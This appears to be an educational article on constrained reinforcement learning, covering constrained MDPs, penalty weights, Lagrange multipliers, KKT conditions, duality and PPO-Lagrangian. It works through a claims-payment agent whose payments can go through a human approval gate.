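# Constrained reinforcement learning with human approval gates

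## Decision processes, constraints and a payment example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do, or on how much harm its actions may cause. Researchers study it for settings where errors can have serious consequences, such as robotics, driving, medical treatment and the training of language models. For example, a software agent that settles claims for a company earns more reward for every claim it pays, including wrongful ones.

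Designers can limit an agent's behavior by penalizing violations during training, removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or checking and correcting its choice before the action is carried out. They can also add an approval gate, a step at which an action runs only if a human reviewer approves it. All of these methods start from the same mathematical model of sequential choice.

### The Markov decision process

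A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives the reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

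The agent interacts with an environment, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as everything outside the agent. A reviewer who can block the agent's payments is therefore part of the environment, and the mathematics of approval gates depends on treating the reviewer this way.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onward,

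$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 today. Two value functions give the expected return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The value of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation

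$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

Anyone who knows $P$ and $r$ can solve this equation directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes this case from reinforcement learning, where the agent has only its own experience to learn from. Policy-gradient methods shift the parameters $\theta$ of a policy along an estimate of $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t G_0 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$, so the higher an episode's return, the more probable its actions become. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s_t, a_t)$ a fraction of the way towards $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$.

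### Adding a budget

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s, a)$ and a budget $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The primary source is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Routledge, 1999). Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue, and treats some of them as constraints on the others. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but most of the ideas here need only one.

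Without a budget, an MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that in a CMDP, the optimal policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting state. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns a reward of 1 and scores 1 on the second measure. The second measure must average at least zero, and the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

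Suppose the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. If it always moves, the second measure averages −0.5, which violates the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint by a margin, and the average reward is 0.25. Moving with probability one third meets the constraint exactly and gives an average reward of 0.5, twice that of the best deterministic policy. The right probability depends on how often the agent starts in each state.

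The optimal policy still needs no memory. Altman proved that for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the current state has the same expected total rewards and costs. This result depends on the constraint being an expected sum.

### Averages, probabilities and rules for every step

"Stay within the limit" can mean quite different things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven formulations in the literature. For present purposes three kinds of limit matter:

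- a limit on average cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)] \le d$;
- a limit on the probability of violation, $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{any violation during the episode}] \le \delta$;
- a rule for every step, $c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi$ at each $t$ with probability one, which is a hard constraint.

The CMDP uses the average limit, which allows bad episodes as long as good ones offset them. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on its remaining charge. If the designer limits only the average energy per trip, some trips can end with a flat battery while others finish with charge to spare.

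An agent with a low rate of wrongful payments per claim can still be very likely to make at least one over many claims. Suppose an agent makes a wrongful payment on 5% of claims, independently. Over 100 claims, it makes five such payments on average, and the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. To hold that probability to 5%, the agent would have to cut its rate from 5% to about 0.05% per claim.

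The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so an average limit of 0.05 on the whole batch guarantees a probability of at most 5%. A 5% limit on the probability does not guarantee an average of 0.05, however. If all 100 payments went wrong together in one batch out of twenty, the probability would be 5% but the average would be five violations per batch. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point for robots that must avoid collisions: a limit on a suitable cumulative cost can imply the probability limit, but the two problems are not equivalent. They also show that the policy-gradient formula applies to either kind of constraint, with the cost or an indicator of violation replacing the return.

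A hard constraint must hold every time, not just on average, so it works only if somebody can check the rule at the moment of action. "No payment above a set amount without a second signature" can be checked this way, but "no wrongful payment" cannot if nobody can tell in advance which claims are wrongful. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) accordingly requires a function that verifies each state and action, and a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system. Without such a model, its hard guarantees are not available.

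A cap on an episode's total cost that must hold with certainty falls between the average and the hard rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that memoryless policies are not sufficient for this kind of cap. In its example, the agent can go left, which brings reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a cap of $\Delta$ units, the best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy based only on the current position cannot take past damage into account, so its only safe option is to go right immediately, which gives the lowest return. Adding the remaining allowance to the state solves this problem, because the cap then becomes a rule that no step may cost more than what is left.

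The choice of limit depends partly on when it must hold. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for cumulative costs are usually designed to meet the limit once training has converged, whereas algorithms for step-by-step limits are typically designed to respect them during training too. Stricter formulations tend to reduce reward, but engineers may have to accept that loss. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) judge that constraints in expectation are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

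### Why a fixed penalty forbids nothing

The simplest way to discourage an action is to subtract a penalty from the reward, replacing $r$ with $r - wc$ for some constant $w$, and leave the rest of the MDP unchanged. Every action remains available, so a violation is still the best choice whenever it gains more reward than $w$ times the expected cost it adds.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each minute it saves, and cutting through a closed corridor usually saves three minutes. If the penalty is 2 per crossing, the robot crosses every time, for a net gain of 1. Raising the penalty to 4 stops these crossings, but the robot will still cross when a delivery comes along on which the corridor saves five minutes. The penalty deters a crossing only when it exceeds the reward for the time saved.

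A fixed penalty also has trouble enforcing a limit on how often the robot crosses. Suppose the owner allows crossings on 5% of trips, and every crossing saves three minutes. The robot always crosses if the penalty is below 3 and never crosses if it is above 3. At exactly 3, crossing and not crossing give the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour 5% over any other frequency. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* generalises the argument. A single combined reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the constrained problem may have only randomised ones, so even the ideal weight is not enough to determine the right policy.

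Only an infinite penalty would outweigh every possible gain, and an agent that learns purely by trial and error would have to break the rule before it learned of the penalty. In practice, more ordinary failures come first. Krasowski and colleagues point to rewards that omit some detail and so lead the agent to learn unsafe behaviour, and to trained policies that do badly in situations unlike those in training.

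Penalties remain common because they are easy to add to any learning algorithm. In the related field of robustness to disturbed inputs, practitioners usually try a range of penalty weights and then keep one fixed throughout training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, identify this practice as the special case of a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. Normally, a Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that changes during training, rising while the agent exceeds the constraint's limit and falling while it is below the limit.

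### Where each mechanism acts

In each pass through the learning loop, the agent observes the state, the policy assigns a probability to every action, and the agent samples one of them, called the proposed action. The action that then runs, which may differ from the proposed one, is called the executed action. The environment returns a reward, a cost and a new state. The training algorithm updates the policy using many such passes.

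A Lagrange multiplier changes the objective that the policy learns to maximise during the update, but it does not block individual actions. An action mask sets the probability of every action outside the permitted action set to zero before sampling, so the agent never proposes one.

Shields and projections act after the agent proposes an action and before it is executed. A shield blocks any action that would make a later violation unavoidable, and a projection substitutes the nearest permitted action. An approval gate acts at the same point, but a person decides whether the action runs. If they refuse, the system runs a fallback action, which is often to do nothing. Any of these interventions can change the executed action, so the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose.

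The guarantees a designer can expect depend largely on where in the loop the constraint is enforced. Mestres and colleagues observe that methods which work through the objective generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Filters on individual actions can guarantee the safety of the running system, but they do not directly address the search for the best policy under a constraint. Many systems therefore need both kinds of method.

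### The payment example

A small example allows the mechanisms to be compared by arithmetic. A payment agent handles a stream of independent claims, 20% of which are wrongful. All claims look the same to the agent, so it cannot tell which are wrongful, and the MDP has a single state. The agent has three actions for each claim.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pay at once | 10 | 1 if the claim is wrongful |
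| Propose payment to a reviewer | −0.5, plus 10 if the reviewer approves | 1 if the claim is wrongful and the reviewer approves |

The fee of 0.5 applies whether or not the reviewer approves the payment. The reviewer knows more about each claim than the agent does, but still rejects 10% of rightful payments and approves 10% of wrongful ones. If the reviewer rejects a payment, the fallback action is to leave the claim unpaid.

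The reward for a payment is 10 whether or not the claim is rightful. Only the cost, which counts wrongful payments, accounts for harm. The budget is $d = 0.05$ per claim, or an average of five wrongful payments per hundred claims.

Each claim takes one decision and doesn't affect the next, so an episode is a single claim and the discount factor is irrelevant. (A designer could instead treat the claims as one endless stream and set the budget at $0.05/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Both versions impose the same limit on a policy that treats all claims alike.) A policy then consists of the probabilities that the agent refuses, pays at once, or asks, which sum to one.

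## Lagrange multipliers and the KKT conditions

The constrained problem is to maximise a policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ while keeping its expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ within a budget $d$, so that $J_C(\pi) \le d$. A Lagrange multiplier replaces the budget with a penalty for each unit of cost. The designer looks for the penalty at which the best policy just meets the budget.

### The Lagrangian

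The Lagrangian combines return, cost and budget in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit by which a policy's cost exceeds the budget $d$, and adds $\lambda$ for every unit by which it falls below. Because $J$ and $J_C$ are both expected discounted sums, the Lagrangian for a fixed $\lambda$ is the expected return under the reward $r - \lambda c$, plus $\lambda d$, which is the same for every policy. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that the constrained MDP then looks like an ordinary MDP from the agent's side, so algorithms for unconstrained problems apply.

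The constrained problem is equivalent to the max-min problem

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi, \lambda).$$

The inner minimisation is over the multiplier, with the policy held fixed. If the policy exceeds the budget, raising the multiplier without limit drives $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the budget, a multiplier of zero minimises $L$, which leaves $L = J(\pi)$. The outer maximisation therefore gives the policy with the highest return, $P^*$, among those within the budget.

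Solution methods usually reverse the order and fix the multiplier $\lambda$ first. The dual function $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$ is the best value of the Lagrangian for a given $\lambda$, and the dual problem is to minimise it over $\lambda \ge 0$. For every such $\lambda$, $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on $P^*$, because any policy within the budget has $L(\pi, \lambda) \ge J(\pi)$. The duality gap is $D^* - P^*$, where $D^*$ is the lowest of these bounds.

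The dual problem is attractive because $D$ is convex, since it is the maximum of many straight lines in $\lambda$, one for each policy. The dual problem also has only one variable per budget, however large the MDP. With a single budget, the designer searches over values of $\lambda$ and solves an ordinary MDP at each one. If the duality gap is zero, the lowest value of $D$ equals the best return the budget allows.

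### The four conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what a policy $\pi^*$ and a price $\lambda^*$ must satisfy together. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state them for general optimisation problems. For a constrained MDP with one budget they become:

- **Stationarity:** $\pi^*$ maximises $L(\pi, \lambda^*)$ over all policies. In other words, it is an optimal policy for the ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda^* c$, so the agent cannot gain by changing its behaviour at the current price.
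- **Primal feasibility:** $J_C(\pi^*) \le d$. The policy stays within the budget.
- **Dual feasibility:** $\lambda^* \ge 0$. The price may be zero, but the designer never pays the agent to cause harm.
- **Complementary slackness:** $\lambda^* \big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0$. Either the policy uses the whole budget or the price is zero. A budget that the agent would respect anyway needs no price.

Any pair that meets all four conditions solves the constrained problem. For every other policy $\pi$ within the budget,

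$$J(\pi) \le L(\pi, \lambda^*) \le L(\pi^*, \lambda^*) = J(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi$ is within the budget and the multiplier is nonnegative, the second is stationarity, and the equality is complementary slackness. This argument holds for any shape of $J$. The converse, that every optimal policy has such a multiplier, requires that the duality gap be zero and that $D$ attain its minimum at a finite multiplier.

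Textbooks usually write stationarity as a gradient equal to zero, which for a policy with parameters $\theta$ is $\nabla_\theta J - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_C = 0$. In a convex problem, any policy that satisfies this condition maximises the Lagrangian. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, because the gradient can also be zero at a local maximum or on a flat stretch far from the best policy.

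Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the optimal value changes as the cost limit moves, where that derivative exists. Relaxing the limit slightly therefore increases the optimal return by about $\lambda^*$ for each extra unit of cost allowed.

### The payment example with two actions

Suppose the payment agent can only refuse a claim or pay it at once, and let $p$ be the probability that it pays. Each payment earns 10 and is wrongful 20% of the time, so

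$$J = 10p, \qquad J_C = 0.2p, \qquad d = 0.05.$$

The budget requires $0.2p \le 0.05$, or $p \le 0.25$. Return rises with $p$, so the best choice is $p = 0.25$, with a return of 2.5 per claim.

The Lagrangian leads to the same answer and also supplies the price:

$$L(p, \lambda) = 10p - \lambda(0.2p - 0.05) = (10 - 0.2\lambda)\,p + 0.05\lambda.$$

When $\lambda < 50$, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is $p = 1$ and $D(\lambda) = 10 - 0.15\lambda$. When $\lambda > 50$, the bracket is negative, so the best choice is $p = 0$ and $D(\lambda) = 0.05\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 50$, where $D$ reaches its minimum of 2.5. This minimum equals the best return within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

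The pair $p = 0.25$, $\lambda = 50$ passes all four tests:

- Stationarity: $10 - 0.2 \times 50 = 0$, so paying and refusing are equally good at this price, and no other value of $p$ does better.
- Primal feasibility: $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, which is within the budget.
- Dual feasibility: $50 \ge 0$.
- Complementary slackness: $50 \times (0.05 - 0.05) = 0$.

The multiplier is 50 because one payment in five is wrongful. The agent therefore makes five payments for each wrongful one, and those five earn 50 in total. If the company raises its budget from 0.05 to 0.06, the agent can pay 30% of claims instead of 25%, and its return rises from 2.5 to 3. This gain of 0.5 is 50 times the increase of 0.01. Once the budget reaches 0.2, the agent can pay every claim. Above that level the budget no longer restricts the agent, so the multiplier is zero.

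### Why the right price does not determine the policy

A designer who knows that $\lambda^* = 50$ might try to fix the price there and train the agent on the priced reward. Prices on either side of 50 produce very different agents:

| Price $\lambda$ | Priced reward for paying | Best policy at that price | Return per claim | Wrongful payments per claim | Bound $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
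| 40 | 2 | Always pay | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | Any $p$ from 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 60 | −2 | Never pay | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With a penalty of 40, the agent makes four times as many wrongful payments as the budget allows, and with a penalty of 60 it pays nobody. The constrained optimum is the mixed policy with $p = 0.25$, but at a penalty of exactly 50 this policy scores no better than any other. Similarly, no fixed penalty could hold the delivery robot to crossing on 5% of trips.

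The correct penalty weight also depends on facts the designer may not have. If 25% of claims were wrongful instead of 20%, the critical weight would be 40, and an agent trained with a weight of 45 would pay no claims instead of all of them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that suitable penalty weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

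In their main example, an agent moves among three regions. From region 0 it can go to region 1 or region 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and at least a third in region 2, while maximizing its time in region 0. The agent solves this problem exactly by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability in every region, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each.

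We can replace the two requirements with a reward of $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2, alongside a reward of 1 for each step in region 0. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in region 0, the most the map allows. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in that region permanently. None of these policies meets both requirements. If both weights equal 1, every region gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the right one.

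Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of the constrained problem are among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, though many other policies may maximise it too. They expect such cases to be common. If every optimal policy of the constrained problem is randomised, the set of maximisers must also contain a deterministic policy, because maximising the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ is an ordinary MDP. Girstl and colleagues infer from the zero duality gap that training on the Lagrangian reward while adjusting the multiplier converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data. The three-region problem is a counterexample, because a zero gap makes the two optimal values equal but does not determine which maximising policy the training produces.

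### Why duality works for decision processes

Strong duality, a duality gap of zero, is a standard property of convex problems, but constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. For example, suppose an agent must pass through two doors in a row to earn a reward of 1, the episode ends if it declines either door, and there is no discounting. If it opens each door with probability $p$, its return is $p^2$. Never opening earns 0 and always opening earns 1, but opening each with probability 0.5 earns 0.25. A concave function would give at least 0.5 there.

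The agent can still obtain 0.5 by tossing one coin at the start and then following one of the two policies throughout. It can also do so without remembering the coin toss, because opening the first door with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1 produces the same pattern of visits and the same return. The relevant averages are therefore of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the problem is linear in those frequencies.

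The state-action occupancy measure of a policy records these frequencies as expected discounted counts:

$$\rho(s, a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}_\pi[s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

The return is $\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ and the cost is $\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a)$, both linear in $\rho$. If $\beta(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, a finite constrained MDP becomes the linear programme

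$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = \beta(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\
& \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The equality is a flow balance, which requires the discounted number of visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Without it, the programme could assign many visits to a profitable state that the agent cannot reach. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this programme to analyse an algorithm whose own objective is not concave in the policy. The algorithm never has to construct $\rho$.

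To recover the policy from a solution, divide each frequency by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

States with a total of zero are unreachable under the solution, so the policy there can be anything, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. But if the real system starts in a state that the designer gave probability zero, the solution doesn't specify what the agent should do.

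Every linear programme has a dual. In the dual of this one, the multiplier appears alongside a value $W(s)$ for each state:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\; \lambda \ge 0} \quad & \sum_s \beta(s)\, W(s) + \lambda d \\
\text{subject to} \quad & W(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \quad \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint is the Bellman equation with the priced reward and an inequality in place of the maximum. At the solution, the policy uses an action only where the inequality holds with equality, which means the action is optimal at the price $\lambda^*$. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) derives the same rule for unconstrained problems with a finite horizon, showing that an optimal occupancy measure puts weight only on Bellman-optimal actions. Stationarity can therefore be checked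 state by state. An agent that sometimes pays and sometimes refuses in the same state can be optimal only if the two actions have equal value at the current price.

The linear programme also limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ budgets, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to mix actions in at most one state, and only two actions there. The payment example has one state and one budget, and its solution mixes two actions.

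### Slater's condition and the zero duality gap

Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly, $J_C(\pi) < d$. In the payment example, the policy that never pays has $J_C(\pi) = 0$, which is below the budget of 0.05, so the condition holds.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that $P^* = D^*$ if the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The theorem applies when the agent can choose any stochastic policy, and it covers continuous states and actions. For finite constrained MDPs the result is older, and *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) traces it to Altman's 1999 book.

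In the proof, let $P(d)$ be the best return for a budget of $d$, and consider the best policies for two budgets $d_1$ and $d_2$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has the average of their occupancy measures. Its return is the average of their returns, and its cost is at most the average of the two budgets. Therefore $P((d_1+d_2)/2)$ is at least the average of $P(d_1)$ and $P(d_2)$. The same argument with other weights shows that $P$ is concave.

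A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is $\lambda^*$, and because the line touches the curve, the bound it gives equals $P^*$. Slater's condition keeps $d$ away from the left-hand edge of the curve, where the only such line might be vertical, leaving no finite $\lambda^*$. In the payment example, the curve is $P(d) = 50d$ up to a budget of 0.2 and stays flat at 10 after that.

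Slater's condition also caps the multiplier. Let $\bar\pi$ be any policy with spare budget. Since $P^* = D(\lambda^*) \ge L(\bar\pi, \lambda^*)$,

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - J(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)}.$$

For the payment agent, taking "never pay" as $\bar\pi$ gives a cap of $(2.5 - 0)/(0.05 - 0) = 50$, which equals the multiplier. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses the existence of such a cap to bound how far a learned policy can exceed its constraint. When there is less room within the budget, the cap is looser and the multiplier may have to be larger.

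Finite problems can have a zero duality gap even without Slater's condition. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that linear inequalities do not need to hold strictly, so a linear programme with a feasible point has a zero gap. Without Slater's condition, a finite constrained MDP therefore loses the upper bound on the multiplier. With continuous actions, the loss can be greater.

### Policies with a limited number of parameters

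A neural network cannot represent every stochastic policy, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Paternain and colleagues address this by assuming that the network comes close. Their parametrisation is $\epsilon$-universal, which means that for any policy there are parameters whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total, in every state. Under this assumption, and with $D_\theta^*$ as the optimal dual value for the network, they state

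$$P^* \ge D_\theta^* \ge P^* - (B_0 + \lambda_\epsilon B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost per step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is almost no price to pay for using parameters. Their formula fits returns that have been multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, which turns them into an average reward per step. For ordinary discounted sums, the paper's lemma on occupancy measures implies another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

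Even on the average scale, the bound can be weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the fraction equals 1, so the permitted loss is already as large as the full range of possible average rewards. The guarantee is useful only if the network approximates policies with an error well below one percentage point. A tight budget weakens the bound further because it tends to raise $\lambda_\epsilon$.

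Ordinary networks probably do not meet the assumption. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most parametrisations in the literature are not universal approximators of distributions, since the network typically outputs only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot, for instance, represent an agent that steers left half the time and right half the time but never goes straight, and constrained problems often call for this kind of mixed behaviour. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) similarly obtains strong duality for parametrised policies by assuming that the parameters can reproduce every stochastic policy.

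The theorem also assumes that one can compute $D(\lambda)$, which means finding the best policy for each $\lambda$. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid that an agent has to cross by one of two bridges. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and −1 for every step elsewhere. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for every $\lambda$, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they used a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and settled only near zero, although the agent did learn to take the safe bridge.

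They then forced groups of neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and the agent could not learn a successful policy with the coarsest grouping. The duality gap is therefore zero when all policies are available, but how close a trained agent gets to zero depends on its network and training algorithm.

The payment example illustrates a further difficulty with training. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of paying through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, a softmax over two actions. The gradient of the Lagrangian is then

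$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (10 - 0.2\lambda)\, p\,(1 - p).$$

When the multiplier is 60, the agent should never pay a claim. But if it currently pays 99.9% of claims, the gradient is only about −0.002, so the agent nearly satisfies the gradient form of stationarity while doing almost the opposite of what it should.

### What the solution does not guarantee

The optimal policy with two actions still pays an average of 25 in every 100 claims without review, and five of those are wrongful. The multiplier has made the agent pay less often, but each payment is as likely to be wrongful as before. The agent also leaves 60 of the 80 rightful claims unpaid because it cannot tell them apart from the wrongful ones.

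The policy meets all four KKT conditions, but about 38% of batches of 100 claims still contain more than five wrongful payments because the budget limits only the average.

A randomised payment rule may also be unacceptable for other reasons. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. A claims department would have trouble justifying to a customer a refusal that was decided at random. In the two-action example, the only deterministic policy within the budget is never to pay, so ruling out randomisation reduces the return from 2.5 to 0.

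If the company wants no wrongful payments, it has to set $d = 0$. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below this budget and Slater's condition fails. The dual function becomes $D(\lambda) = \max(0,\, 10 - 0.2\lambda)$, which reaches its minimum of 0 at $\lambda = 50$. The duality gap is still zero because the problem is a linear program, but every multiplier from 50 upwards is now optimal, so the optimal multipliers no longer have an upper bound. An algorithm that raises the multiplier after each violation and lowers it only when costs fall below the budget will never lower it.

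With continuous actions, there may be no multiplier large enough to make the agent satisfy the constraint. Suppose the agent chooses the size $x$ of a payment between 0 and 1, with reward $x$, cost $x^2$ and a budget of zero. The only permitted payment is $x = 0$. For any multiplier $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, the agent's best choice is $x = 1/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero.

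The softmax function creates a similar problem even with two actions. It computes

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta_{s,b}}},$$

and an exponential is positive for every finite parameter, so each action keeps some probability. Under a zero budget, no softmax policy in the payment example is feasible. Training can make payments very rare, but rare events still happen in a large system. If the parameter for refusing exceeds the parameter for paying by 10, the agent pays about 45 claims in a million, and about nine of those payments are wrongful.

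## Training an agent with a Lagrange multiplier

A designer who can write an agent's return and cost as formulas can solve for the right multiplier directly, as in the payment example. For a learning agent, the training algorithm has to estimate both quantities from samples and adjust the multiplier during training. PPO-Lagrangian is a common way to do this. It adds a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves on each batch of data.

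### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Each iteration starts with the agent running its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm records the states, actions, rewards and costs, and averages the total cost per episode to get the measured cost $\hat J_C$.

It then estimates two advantages for each action. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the policy there, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost. Two neural networks, called critics, estimate the values, one for reward and one for cost. A single critic trained on the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed. Girstl and colleagues note that after a large change the whole value function has to adapt, which is slow. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam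 and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for this reason.

The next step updates the policy on the combined advantage

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Stooke and colleagues divide by $1 + \lambda$ because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large changes in the policy. If $u_t(\theta)$ is the new probability of the action taken at step $t$ divided by its old probability, PPO maximises

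$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(u_t(\theta)\, A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t(\theta),\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and others less likely, but the agent gains nothing by pushing the ratio past 1.2 or below 0.8. (Designers can choose other limits.)

Suppose the payment agent currently pays half of all claims. Paying then has a reward advantage of $10 - 5 = 5$ and an average cost advantage of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 40$, the combined advantage is $(5 - 4)/41$, or about 0.02, so PPO raises the probability of paying to roughly 60% at most. At $\lambda = 60$, the combined advantage is negative, so PPO lowers the probability.

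Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that results are sensitive to $\eta$ and to the starting value of $\lambda$. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the constraint.

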